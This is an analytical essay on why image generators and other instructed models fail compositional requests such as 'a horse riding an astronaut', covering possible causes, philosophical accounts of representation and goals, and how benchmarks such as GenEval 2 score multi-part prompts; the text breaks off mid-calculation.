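# Compositional instruction failures in generative models as evidence about how instructed goals are represented

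## What a compositional failure is and what could cause it

A compositional failure is an output that contains the things a request named but combines them incorrectly. In the best-known case, image generators released in 2022 were asked for "a horse riding an astronaut" and produced an astronaut riding a horse, with the right figures and action but the roles swapped.

Failures of this kind bear on whether systems that take instructions internally represent what they are asked to do. The *instructed goal* is the outcome a user requests. A *goal representation* is an internal state of the model that encodes the instructed goal and steers the output towards it. A picture with the roles swapped may be evidence that the generator had no goal representation, but a generator that had one and went wrong at a later point could have produced the same picture.

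### The dispute over the horse and the astronaut

Google introduced its image generator Imagen in May 2022. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) credited it with "a deep level of language understanding". They also released DrawBench, a set of 200 test prompts in 11 categories. One category, "Conflicting", includes the prompt "A horse riding an astronaut". In an appendix, they acknowledged that Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 both struggled with this category, although Imagen often produced some good pictures of a panda making latte art.

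In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus (2022) discussed one such failure. Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, but all four of its attempts at a horse riding an astronaut were wrong. Defenders of the system offered several explanations. The AI researcher Joscha Bach joked that Imagen had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, suggested that it had enough common sense to reject the scene, and Gaspar Begus of Berkeley wondered whether it had learned how such figures usually go together. Marcus rejected all of these because Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist posting as bneyshabur (2022), had got Imagen to draw the scene by rewording the prompt. He argued that if the system could draw the picture, the fault had to lie in the connection between language and image. Marcus acknowledged that his evidence was thin, because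 Google had not let him try Imagen and he had to rely on pictures from the Imagen paper and other people's posts.

In 2024 Marcus repeated the test on DALL-E 3, adding a bowl of cherries to the prompt so that it wouldn't match a famous one word for word, and did not get an image of a horse riding. Google's Gemini produced one correct image out of three after several rounds of prompting. In *Image generation* (2025), Marcus scored Google's Imagen 4 at zero out of four.

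At least one image model has since succeeded on this example. In April 2026 the blogger Simon Willison (2026) posted an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A single picture gives no success rate, but a small repeated test also suggests improvement. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT 17 unusual requests, with three tries at each. It had failed 11 of them in November 2024, but by July 2025 it failed only four of those 11.

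### How a request becomes an output

A text-to-image diffusion model has two main components. In Imagen, the text encoder is a language model that learned from text alone, and it turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that stand for the words in their context. The image component starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step it consults the vectors through cross-attention: each region of the emerging image computes how relevant each word's vector is and takes in a weighted mixture. Two further models then enlarge the result. In training, Saharia and colleagues minimised

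$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \hat{x}_\theta(\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\;c)-x\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $c$ contains the vectors of its caption, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise at step $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight given to that step. The model learns to recover the image from a noisy version of it and the caption.

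When the model generates, it exaggerates the influence of the text. It estimates the noise in the current image $z_t$ twice, with the caption and without, and moves along the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+w\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)]$$

Classifier-free guidance with a weight $w$ above 1 pushes the image further towards the text than the model otherwise would. It amplifies whatever the vectors convey, but it cannot supply a distinction they lack.

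A typical language model, which has no separate renderer, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each a vector, and passes the vectors through layers in which each position draws information from earlier ones. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the instruction influences the answer as part of the preceding text. Newer image generators use some of this approach. According to The Decoder's *Google's latest image model Nano Banana Pro*, Google's model performs a reasoning step before rendering, and Google Cloud describes the whole Nano Banana family similarly. Such a model can preserve a request through the reasoning step and still render it incorrectly.

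A robot policy takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. In a vision-language-action model such as π0.5, a pretrained vision-language model processes the images and words, and a second network uses the result to generate a short sequence of continuous movements with a method related to diffusion. A world action model also learns how the scene will change, for instance by predicting future video frames. The robot carries out the movements, and the policy runs again on new camera images. Words make up little of the input. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts them at dozens of tokens, compared with hundreds or thousands for the images.

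### Parts, relations and unusual requests

Compositionality concerns "how sentences are put together out of their parts" (Marcus, *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*). Researchers test for it by breaking a request into *atoms*, elements that a scorer can check one at a time, such as an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. In 2022 the DeWeese lab at Berkeley asked the Imagen team for an image of a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. The shapes and colours are atoms, and so is each "on", which relates two objects. Imagen got the red cone and the green cube right, but it left out the grey cube and put the red cone on a blue cube.

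That picture contained a cube and the colour blue, but the blue object was the cylinder. *Binding* is keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. The horse and astronaut example poses the same problem with the roles of rider and mount instead of colours.

A *nested instruction* contains another instruction, condition or description that the system must resolve first. Davis asked ChatGPT to sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground. Somewhere along the way the system has to work out that these are the wheels. (It did.)

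The word "counterfactual" has two uses in this literature. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a study of language models, uses it for a changed rule, as in a question about where objects stand in a room after the compass directions have been rotated. The study also checks separately whether the model understood the change. In the robot tests by Fang and colleagues, the rules stay the same, and the word refers to an instruction to do a feasible task that the demonstrations for that scene seldom or never showed, such as picking up an object that had only stood in the background.

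### Two things a wrong output leaves open

An output can fail to follow the user's instructions and still be a good answer to the problem the model learned to solve. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) distinguishes predicting the next token on a web page from following instructions, and OpenAI added a round of training on human feedback because these objectives differ. Imagen learned to recover pictures from noise, so if the astronaut is on top in nearly every training picture with a horse and an astronaut, putting the astronaut on top is a sensible guess. Robot policies mostly learn to copy demonstrations, and if the demonstrations in a scene cover only a few tasks, a policy can copy them fairly well without using the instruction. When Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction, some policies still completed most of the standard tasks.

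A single wrong output is also weak evidence of how often the system goes wrong. An image generator's starting noise depends on a number called the random seed. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model, for four objects of various kinds under five different seeds, with 480 images per seed. Accuracy ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% across the seeds. On new kinds of object, the best seed was still more accurate than the worst, at 38.3% compared with 17.5%. The seed influences where objects tend to appear, and some objects tend to be missing when the seed crowds them into a small area.

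How successes are counted also matters. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the system fourteen hard prompts and found that for five of them, at least one of the ten images was fully right. If the draws are independent, a generator that is right one time in ten will pass such a test about 65% of the time, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. Small samples can also make a generator look worse than it is. One that is right a quarter of the time will produce four wrong images in a row about 32% of the time, so Imagen 4's zero for four does not by itself establish a stable failure.

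A stable failure persists across seeds and repeated tries. ChatGPT's failure to draw an aeroplane with eagle's wings may be an example. It failed three times in November 2024 and, as Davis reports, three more times in July 2025, when it kept drawing ordinary wings alongside the feathered ones. When a failure is only occasional, the same prompt can produce the right picture, but some of the right pictures will be luck if only two arrangements are likely, such as left or right.

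### Five possible causes

Things can go wrong at several points between the request and the verdict on the output. Applied to the horse and the astronaut, the possibilities are these:

1. *Misreading.* The system converts the request into a state that stands for a different request. The vectors for "a horse riding an astronaut" come out much like those for "an astronaut riding a horse", and the image component draws what it received.

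2. *Unbound parts.* The state carries a horse, an astronaut and riding, but not which of the two rides. The image component has to settle the matter somehow, and settles it the usual way.

3. *Loss to a training prior.* The state does specify the horse as rider. A training prior, meaning a tendency learned from frequent examples to produce the usual outcome whatever the request, outweighs it as the image forms. Jiang and colleagues found something close to this in robots. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, and it recovered the newly requested object while the arm mostly went for the object that the scene's original instruction had named.

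4. *Failure of execution.* The state specifies the horse as rider and steers the image that way, but the image component cannot produce the pose, and the nearest thing it can draw is the familiar scene. A suggestive case comes from Marcus, who asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It kept drawing a tree growing out of the monkey, even after its own text had named the mistake. In robotics, Fang and colleagues partly isolate this cause by counting contact with the right object separately from completion of the task.

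5. *Scoring error.* The output is right, or right on a fair reading, and the scorer marks it wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* records how far scorers can differ. In September 2022 the blog's author judged that Imagen had met three of five elaborate prompts. A professional labelling team looked at the same pictures and allowed one, objecting among other things that a bell looked more like a globe and that a red basketball was orange. A strict scorer might likewise count a horse slung across an astronaut's shoulders as cargo and not as a rider.

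Misreading, unbound parts, a strong prior and failed execution can all produce the same picture of an astronaut on a horse. A scoring error involves a different picture but produces the same entry in a table of results, which is often all that readers of a benchmark see. These causes have different implications for how the system represents the instructed goal. A system that misreads the request never represents that goal. If the parts are unbound, the system represents them but not their arrangement. If a strong prior overrides the request, the information is present but lacks *causal control*, the property that changing an internal state changes the output in the matching way. The system could have represented the full goal only if the failure was in execution or scoring. The causes can also combine, since a prior more easily overrides a weakly bound request.

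Imagen drew the scene when the prompt was worded differently, which counts against a flat inability to render it. The training prior could still explain the failed horse picture, because a fuller wording may do more to override the usual picture. The success also doesn't show whether the model had misread the original request or failed to bind its parts together. Marcus therefore went too far when he wrote that the failure "can only have one explanation", namely that the system does not understand the prompt. His essay makes a better point about the successes. A correct picture of an astronaut riding a horse is also weak evidence of understanding, since a generator that matched the keywords and drew the usual scene would have produced it too.

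## Conceptual arguments: what it takes to understand a request

Getting from a wrong picture to a lack of understanding takes several steps, and Marcus's essay leaves some of them out. With the gaps filled, the argument runs like this:

1. The model reliably draws an astronaut riding a horse on request, and reliably fails to draw a horse riding an astronaut.
2. If the model could represent a request for a horse riding an astronaut, it would draw one at least some of the time.
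3. So the model cannot represent that request.
4. Anything that can represent an astronaut riding a horse can also represent a horse riding an astronaut.
5. So the model cannot represent a request for an astronaut riding a horse either, even though it draws one.

Line 3 is a claim about one kind of request. Line 5 is a much stronger claim, because it implies that even the model's successes don't show understanding. Critics who think that a generator understands no requests at all need a claim like this.

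Premise 1 is a factual claim about a particular model, and establishing it takes more than a few pictures. Premises 2 and 4 are harder to assess, and both depend on what "represent" means.

### Competence and performance

Premise 2 assumes that an ability will show in the output. The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when using that knowledge, gives a reason to doubt this. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". English speakers also stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked", although they know the grammar, because the sentence overloads their working memory. Firestone (2020) gives both examples in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* and argues that researchers should allow for the same gap between competence and performance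 in machines.

Removing an obstacle to performance can reveal an ability, but it can also strengthen the case that the ability is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at a supported one. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

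Firestone describes three ways to remove such obstacles when comparing people with machines:

- Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a vision network mistake a cat for a dog. When one team put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
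- They can give people a machine's limitation. Networks confidently label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until people have to choose from the network's own list of labels. They then agree with the network more often than chance would predict.
- They can fit the task to each system. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same collapse once researchers chose the patches to suit the networks.

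A bad picture of "a horse riding an astronaut" doesn't necessarily show that an image generator misunderstood the request, since a person who understood it might also draw it badly. For a fairer test that doesn't require drawing, researchers could add noise to finished pictures of this scene and its reverse, then measure whether the matching caption helps the model remove the noise more than the reversed caption does. Controlled training experiments similarly look for capabilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit.

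So premise 2 should say that a model that could represent the request would draw the scene *if nothing else prevented it*. Some failures still count as evidence under this qualified premise. Firestone's example is a study that trained nine vision networks to judge relations between shapes. They easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People and networks had the same labels, and differences in visual acuity could not explain why people did better.

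Claims about human performance need the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging a nonhuman system against an inflated idea of what people can do. Without data on how often people would draw the horse correctly at the first attempt, it isn't clear that models should be held to a standard of 100%.

### Systematicity

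The best-known case for something like premise 4 is made in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The paper argues against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units, much like today's neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people who can say one sentence can also say related ones. For example, any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book might not be able to, because they could have learned one entry without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this connection between a speaker's abilities *systematicity*.

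They argued that thought is systematic too, and that this needs an explanation. They proposed that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different positions, so a mind that can form one can form the other. They expected animals to be systematic as well. An animal that wasn't might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, yet be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger, and they were prepared to bet that such animals are rare. Vocabulary isn't systematic in this way, because a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". A reversed request is therefore a better test of systematicity than a request with an unfamiliar noun.

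A generator that could put astronauts on horses but never horses on astronauts would be like the creature that can't learn the reverse. It is less clear that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument supports premise 4, because they also held that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity. A network could have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "the girl as loved", with no connection to any unit for "John as loved". It could then represent "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". If they were right about networks, premise 4 is false of them and line 5 doesn't follow. A generator might represent an astronaut riding a horse as a single rigid pattern and have no representation of the reverse.

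One could save premise 4 by refusing to count a rigid pattern as a representation. The premise would then be true by definition, and line 5 would mean only that the model lacks one demanding kind of representation. For some states, philosophers do require that a system able to represent that *a* is F and *b* is G also be able to represent *a* as G. But they usually apply this requirement only to conceptual thought, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, perceptual experience is often given as an example of nonconceptual content.

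The main connectionist reply was that networks can contain structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement. A scheme that Paul Smolensky published in 1990 shows how this can work. Let the vectors $h$ and $a$ stand for the horse and the astronaut, and $r$ and $m$ for the roles of rider and mount. Adding all four vectors gives the same total for both scenes, so the arrangement is lost. Multiplying each figure by its role before adding preserves it:

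$$S = h\,r^{\top} + a\,m^{\top}$$

If $r$ and $m$ have length 1 and are at right angles, then $S\,r = h$, so a later stage of the network can recover the rider. The reversed scene, $a\,r^{\top} + h\,m^{\top}$, uses the same four vectors.

Whether such schemes answered the challenge remained in dispute. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's among several proposed answers and concludes that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. One difficulty was that Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation that did not simply build a conventional symbol system out of network units. That condition is important for a theory of the human mind but matters much less here, since a generator containing something like $S$ would have bound the horse to the role of rider whether or not its architecture counted as a conventional symbol system.

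Nobody writes $S$ into a modern model by hand, so the question is whether training produces anything similar. Training can at least produce more than a phrase book. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they left a quarter of the possible games out of the training set, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on a test set that included those games, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without this omission. A stored list of known games could not have done this. But the result covers only one game with strict rules, and it doesn't show that a model can correctly represent riders and mounts.

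### When an internal state represents something

Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". In that sense every model represents every request, so line 3 is trivially false. Philosophers require more of a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria and suggests how to test each in a language model.

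The state must carry *information* about the property in question, here which figure is the rider. If $Z$ is that property and $h$ is now the model's activations, a probe that predicts $Z$ from $h$ with an average cross-entropy loss $L$ sets a minimum on the information they share:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

If the horse is the rider in half the requests, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about who rides.

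Something can carry information without representing anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, though no system uses it to represent anything. Information also doesn't distinguish correct representations from incorrect ones. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person in prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right, even though their internal states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's. By the same reasoning, a text encoder that swapped the roles in every request would pass Harding's information test, because the probe would learn to swap them back.

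Harding's second criterion is *use*. Researchers remove the information about one property from the activations, change as little else as possible, and check whether the output deteriorates in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses a state that encodes singular or plural, erasing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not meet the criterion, because it changes the tense rather than the number.

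The last criterion is that the state could *misrepresent* the property. Harding tests this by editing the activations towards the correct value and checking whether the output improves. She distinguishes a state that encodes the wrong value from one that encodes no value. The edit could therefore distinguish a misread request from one whose parts were not bound together, since only a misread request leaves a wrong value to correct.

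Harding draws on Shea (2018), who holds that a component represents a property when it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has made stable. This account is awkward for image generators, because a state that leads the model to put the astronaut on top may serve the task it was trained on and still be an error in the task users set. Harding stipulates the task for each investigation, and acknowledges that it is hard to say which task counts when a model is trained in several stages.

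Yetman rejects the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, even though the map still represents Toronto. Similarly, a generator could encode the roles perfectly, only for a later stage to reverse them every time. This is a counterexample to premise 2, since the model would fail on every request while representing all of them.

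Most of this literature concerns states that describe something. Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have built their theories around these descriptive states and neglected *directive* ones, which shape what a system does. Yetman explicitly sets goal-like states aside. The difference is important for instructed goals because a state can record that the user asked for a horse riding an astronaut, much as it might record that the prompt was in English, without making the picture more likely to show this.

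### Attributing goals from behaviour or from internals

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, an observer takes the *intentional stance* by treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. If this reliably predicts what the system does, then the system has those beliefs and goals, and no particular internal state has to correspond to them. Premise 2 is easier to defend on this view than on Harding's. If assuming that a generator is trying to draw what the user asked for predicts its pictures badly, and assuming that it is drawing the usual scene for those words predicts them well, then the instructed goal is the wrong one to attribute to it.

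Several attributions of goals and beliefs can predict the same pictures. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this problem is worse for language models than for animals. An observer can assume that a dog wants food, and so infer from its behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. The same uncertainty applies to an image generator that keeps putting the astronaut on top. It may have misread the request, or a training prior may have overridden it.

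Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to settle such questions by examining a system's internals. He proposes *thought logging*, a system that would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes (attitudes towards particular states of affairs) over time. An entry might read "Goal: I win this game of chess". The log would need to record whole propositions, not just the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". It would also need to record the attitude towards each proposition, since a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

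Chalmers admits that current methods fall well short of this. A probe needs examples with known answers. Researchers can know where the pieces are on an Othello board, but they have no comparable record of a model's goals. An instruction provides a label for what the user asked, but not for whether the model adopted it as a goal. Chalmers therefore emphasizes interventions as well as probes. In the Othello model, researchers edited the activations so that a black piece on one square became white, and the model's moves changed to suit the edited board.

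### Four tests for an instructed goal

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Doing the same for instructed goals yields four tests.

*Sensitivity*: the output changes with the instruction when everything else stays the same. For the horse and the astronaut, it can be measured as

$$\Delta = P(\text{horse rides}\mid \text{horse requested as rider}) - P(\text{horse rides}\mid \text{astronaut requested as rider})$$

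Suppose a generator puts the horse on top in 30% of its pictures when users ask for that, and in 5% when they ask for the opposite. It gets the unusual request wrong most of the time, but $\Delta$ is 0.25, so word order affects the picture. If both figures were 30%, the generator would still succeed occasionally, but not because of the word order.

*Decodability*: a probe can recover the requested arrangement from the activations, including for requests that it did not see in training.

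*Causal control*: editing that state, and as little else as possible, changes the output to match the edit.

*Recombination*: the same parts work in arrangements that the system has not met before.

The tests can give different results for the same generator, as four hypothetical examples show. A *keyword matcher* detects which objects the prompt mentions and draws the most common scene that contains them. A generator with an *unread note* has a text encoder that correctly records who rides whom for any pair, but its image component uses only the names of the objects. One with *fixed role features* has separate units for "astronaut as rider", "astronaut as mount", "horse as rider", "horse as mount" and "panda as rider", but none for "panda as mount". One with a *scrambled code* stores the roles in a form that varies from prompt to prompt, which its image component can decode but an ordinary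 probe cannot.

| Invented generator | Sensitivity | Decodability | Causal control | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unread note | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails in the picture |
| Fixed role features | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Scrambled code | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The keyword matcher fails every test but still draws a perfect astronaut on a horse. Nobody could distinguish it from the generator with the unread note by looking at the pictures, although only the generator represents the requested arrangement. Similarly, a robot arm that reaches smoothly for the usual object when someone has asked for another is competently pursuing the wrong target. The generator with fixed role features can reverse the horse and the astronaut but can't put a horse on a panda, so success on one reversal is poor evidence of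 recombination. With the scrambled code, the probe would fail because of its own limits, and researchers would have to demonstrate control by transplanting the whole state from one prompt into another.

The best direct evidence for a goal representation is a single state from which the goal can be decoded and through which it can be causally controlled. If these properties are found in two different states, the decodable one might be an unread note that has no effect on the output. Recombination tests whether the goal is also built from reusable parts. The reliable failure in premise 1 shows that the model is insensitive to one reversal, which is consistent with the keyword matcher, the unread note, and a generator that can represent this goal but can't draw it.

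### Understanding by degrees

Understanding may come in degrees and vary by domain, so it may be a mistake to ask whether a system that passes some tests and fails others understands requests at all. The networks in Firestone's example had learned "touching" and "inside" but not "same", and a generator might similarly handle colours well and roles poorly. Chalmers takes this view of beliefs. People also give many wrong answers, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. When a model's answer changes with the prompt, he suggests that it makes different judgements at different times. Harding also treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

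The objection is that a claim this flexible is hard to refute, because every success counts as understanding and every failure marks the edge of a domain or a problem with performance. If a generator is asked for a horse riding a person and puts the horse underneath, a defender can still claim that it understands riding as long as the rider is human. Fodor and Pylyshyn faced a version of this complaint about people. Their opponents argued against an unlimited grammatical competence by citing sentences that almost nobody can follow, such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that competence interacts with limited resources. That reply was respectable because it had testable consequences. People do better with more time or with pencil and paper, and they easily follow other long sentences, such as the one about the house that Jack built.

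Defenders of a generator can meet the same standard if they name the domain and the obstacle in advance and predict what will happen when someone removes the obstacle. For example, someone who claims that a generator represents who rides whom but can't draw the pose should predict that a probe will find the rider for new pairs of figures, and that editing the state will change the picture wherever the pose is easy to draw. If the probe performs at chance and the edits don't change the picture, those results count strongly against the claim. Sceptics who attribute every correct picture to keywords should likewise say in advance which reversed requests, at what success rate, would change their minds.

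## Benchmark scores on image requests with many parts

A benchmark tests a generator on hundreds of prompts, so its result doesn't depend on one famous example. Researchers choose the prompts, decide who or what judges each picture, and combine the judgments into a score. Changing either the judge or the method of combining judgments can shift the score by more than ten points, even when the pictures stay the same.

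### GenEval and its audit

GenEval (2023) has 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, a colour, a count from two to four, a position such as "left of", and two objects with a colour each. Scoring is automatic. An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, draws a box around each object it finds. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies the colours, and a formula compares the positions of the boxes.

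*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked this software against 23,226 human annotations. Three people judged each picture from eight generators, six of which were also tested with longer, rewritten prompts. The software scored Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, at 44.8%, and people scored it at 42.5%. The software scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, at 75.4%, which was 17.7 points below the human score of 93.1%. With the rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures, the highest score in the study.

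People accepted roughly seven in ten of the Gemini pictures that the detector recorded as failures. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector stayed the same while generated pictures came to look less like those in COCO. When a newer generator correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms and hands while its birds are in the sky. The detector's training had biased it towards familiar scenes, but tests of composition need unusual ones.

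A later check gave a similar result. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) built a system that inspects and redraws its own pictures. GenEval's software rejected 227 of the results, but when they had GPT-5.5 check those 227, it judged that 190 met the request.

Replacing the detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combined a detector that accepts any object name with language models that parse the prompt and match synonyms. On 500 pictures, its scores correlated weakly with human ratings (0.222), though better than those from GenEval's method (−0.030). SANEval's correlation fell to 0.104 when the researchers stopped rounding the average human rating.

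### Atoms and whole prompts in GenEval 2

People judged the old prompts nearly solved, so Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 harder ones, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Templates combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and counts from two to seven, mostly at random. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms: two counts, two attributes, two objects and a relation. The words "a" and "and" are not counted as atoms.

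For half of the prompts, people checked each picture atom by atom. The table gives the percentage of atoms they marked correct for the four strongest generators in the study.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
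| Flux.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |

The best two generators almost never left out an object, but they got three or four in ten positions wrong. Many of the attribute errors were binding errors. The verbs tested, "chasing", "jumping over" and "playing with", come closest to testing who does what to whom, as a request for a horse riding an astronaut would. They are a lenient test of roles, though, because a sheep playing with a pig looks much the same as a pig playing with a sheep.

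A prompt counts as a success only if every atom in it is right. In December 2025, Qwen-Image had the highest success rate, 35.8%, with rewritten prompts. Gemini had the highest rate with the original wording, 31.0%, and its rate fell from 58% on prompts with three atoms to 4% on prompts with ten.

### A score that gives partial credit

Having people check every atom is slow, so Kamath and colleagues also proposed an automatic score, Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model answers one question per atom, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?", and the score uses the probability $p_k$ that it gives to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates how many atoms are right. For whole prompts the score is the geometric mean over the $K$ atoms:

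$$g=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)^{1/K}$$

The geometric mean tracks human verdicts well. Given one picture that people accepted and one that they rejected, it scores the accepted picture higher about 94.5% of the time. But it isn't a success rate, and *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which uses it as its main measure, notes that it isn't the proportion of passed constraints either. Suppose the judge gives nine of ten atoms a 100% probability of being right and the last a probability of 1%. The picture fails the prompt, yet its score is $0.01^{1/10}\approx 0.63$. With only three atoms, the same mistake would give a score of 0.22, so a single error lowers the score less in a long prompt. Gemini's whole-prompt result was 31.0% by human judgment and 44.6 by Soft-TIFA.

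The judging model is also weakest on verbs, the atoms that matter most for questions about roles. Averaged over the four strongest generators, people marked 65.0% of the verbs as right, while the automatic score was 31.4.

### Scores for newer generators

*GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports geometric mean scores of 81.04 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 59.73 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. The fair comparison is with Gemini's 44.6, not the human figure of 35.8%, and it still shows a large improvement in under a year. The 81.04 score does not indicate how many of GPT-Image-2's pictures were entirely right.

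Bai and colleagues also ran T2I-CoReBench, a benchmark that scores composition and reasoning separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, with 1,080 prompts and about 13,500 yes/no questions. The composition prompts list many instances, attributes, relations or pieces of text. The reasoning prompts require the generator to work something out, as nested instructions do. GPT-Image-2 scored 94.9 for composition and 78.7 for reasoning. Relations were again the weakest part of composition, at 88.6, compared with 96.8 for instances.

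This benchmark is lenient in a different way because it scores each image by the share of its elements that are correct. With 12 or 13 questions per prompt and 94.9% of elements correct, only about half the images would have no errors if errors were independent.

The reasoning average combines scores ranging from 55.1 to 97.3, and the lowest is for prompts that describe an aftermath and ask for what came before. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes a puddle with three stones in it and a scarf on a fence, and the generator has to draw the scene before the thaw. Qwen-Image-2.1 drew the puddle. GPT-Image-2 drew the expected snowman but added a fourth stone and left a second scarf on the fence. Both errors lower the reasoning score, although Qwen-Image-2.1 apparently failed to infer the requested scene, while GPT-Image-2 inferred it and got details wrong.

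The same generator scores much lower on harder prompts. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that they expected current models to fail, such as a request for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. GPT-Image-2 met every requirement in 10.2% of the tasks that could be scored. Its successor, GPT-Image-2.5, did so in 14.9%, and Nano Banana Pro led the image models with 23.9%. With partial credit, the three scored 23.4, 29.6 and 40.0, in the same order. The scoring program drops a task when it cannot find the evidence it needs in the picture, so the generators were not all scored on exactly the same tasks.

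GPT-Image-2 scores 94.9, 81.0 and 10.2 on three benchmarks that all use prompts with many requirements. Readers who don't know a benchmark's prompts and scoring rule can learn little from its score about whether a model can combine parts.

### What multiplication predicts

Low scores on whole prompts look like evidence that generators can handle parts but can't put them together. Some of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose a generator gets every atom right with the same probability $p$, at every prompt length, and that its errors are independent. A prompt with $n$ atoms then succeeds with probability $p^n$, and the average over equal numbers of prompts with 3 to 10 atoms is

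$$\bar P=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10}p^{\,n}$$

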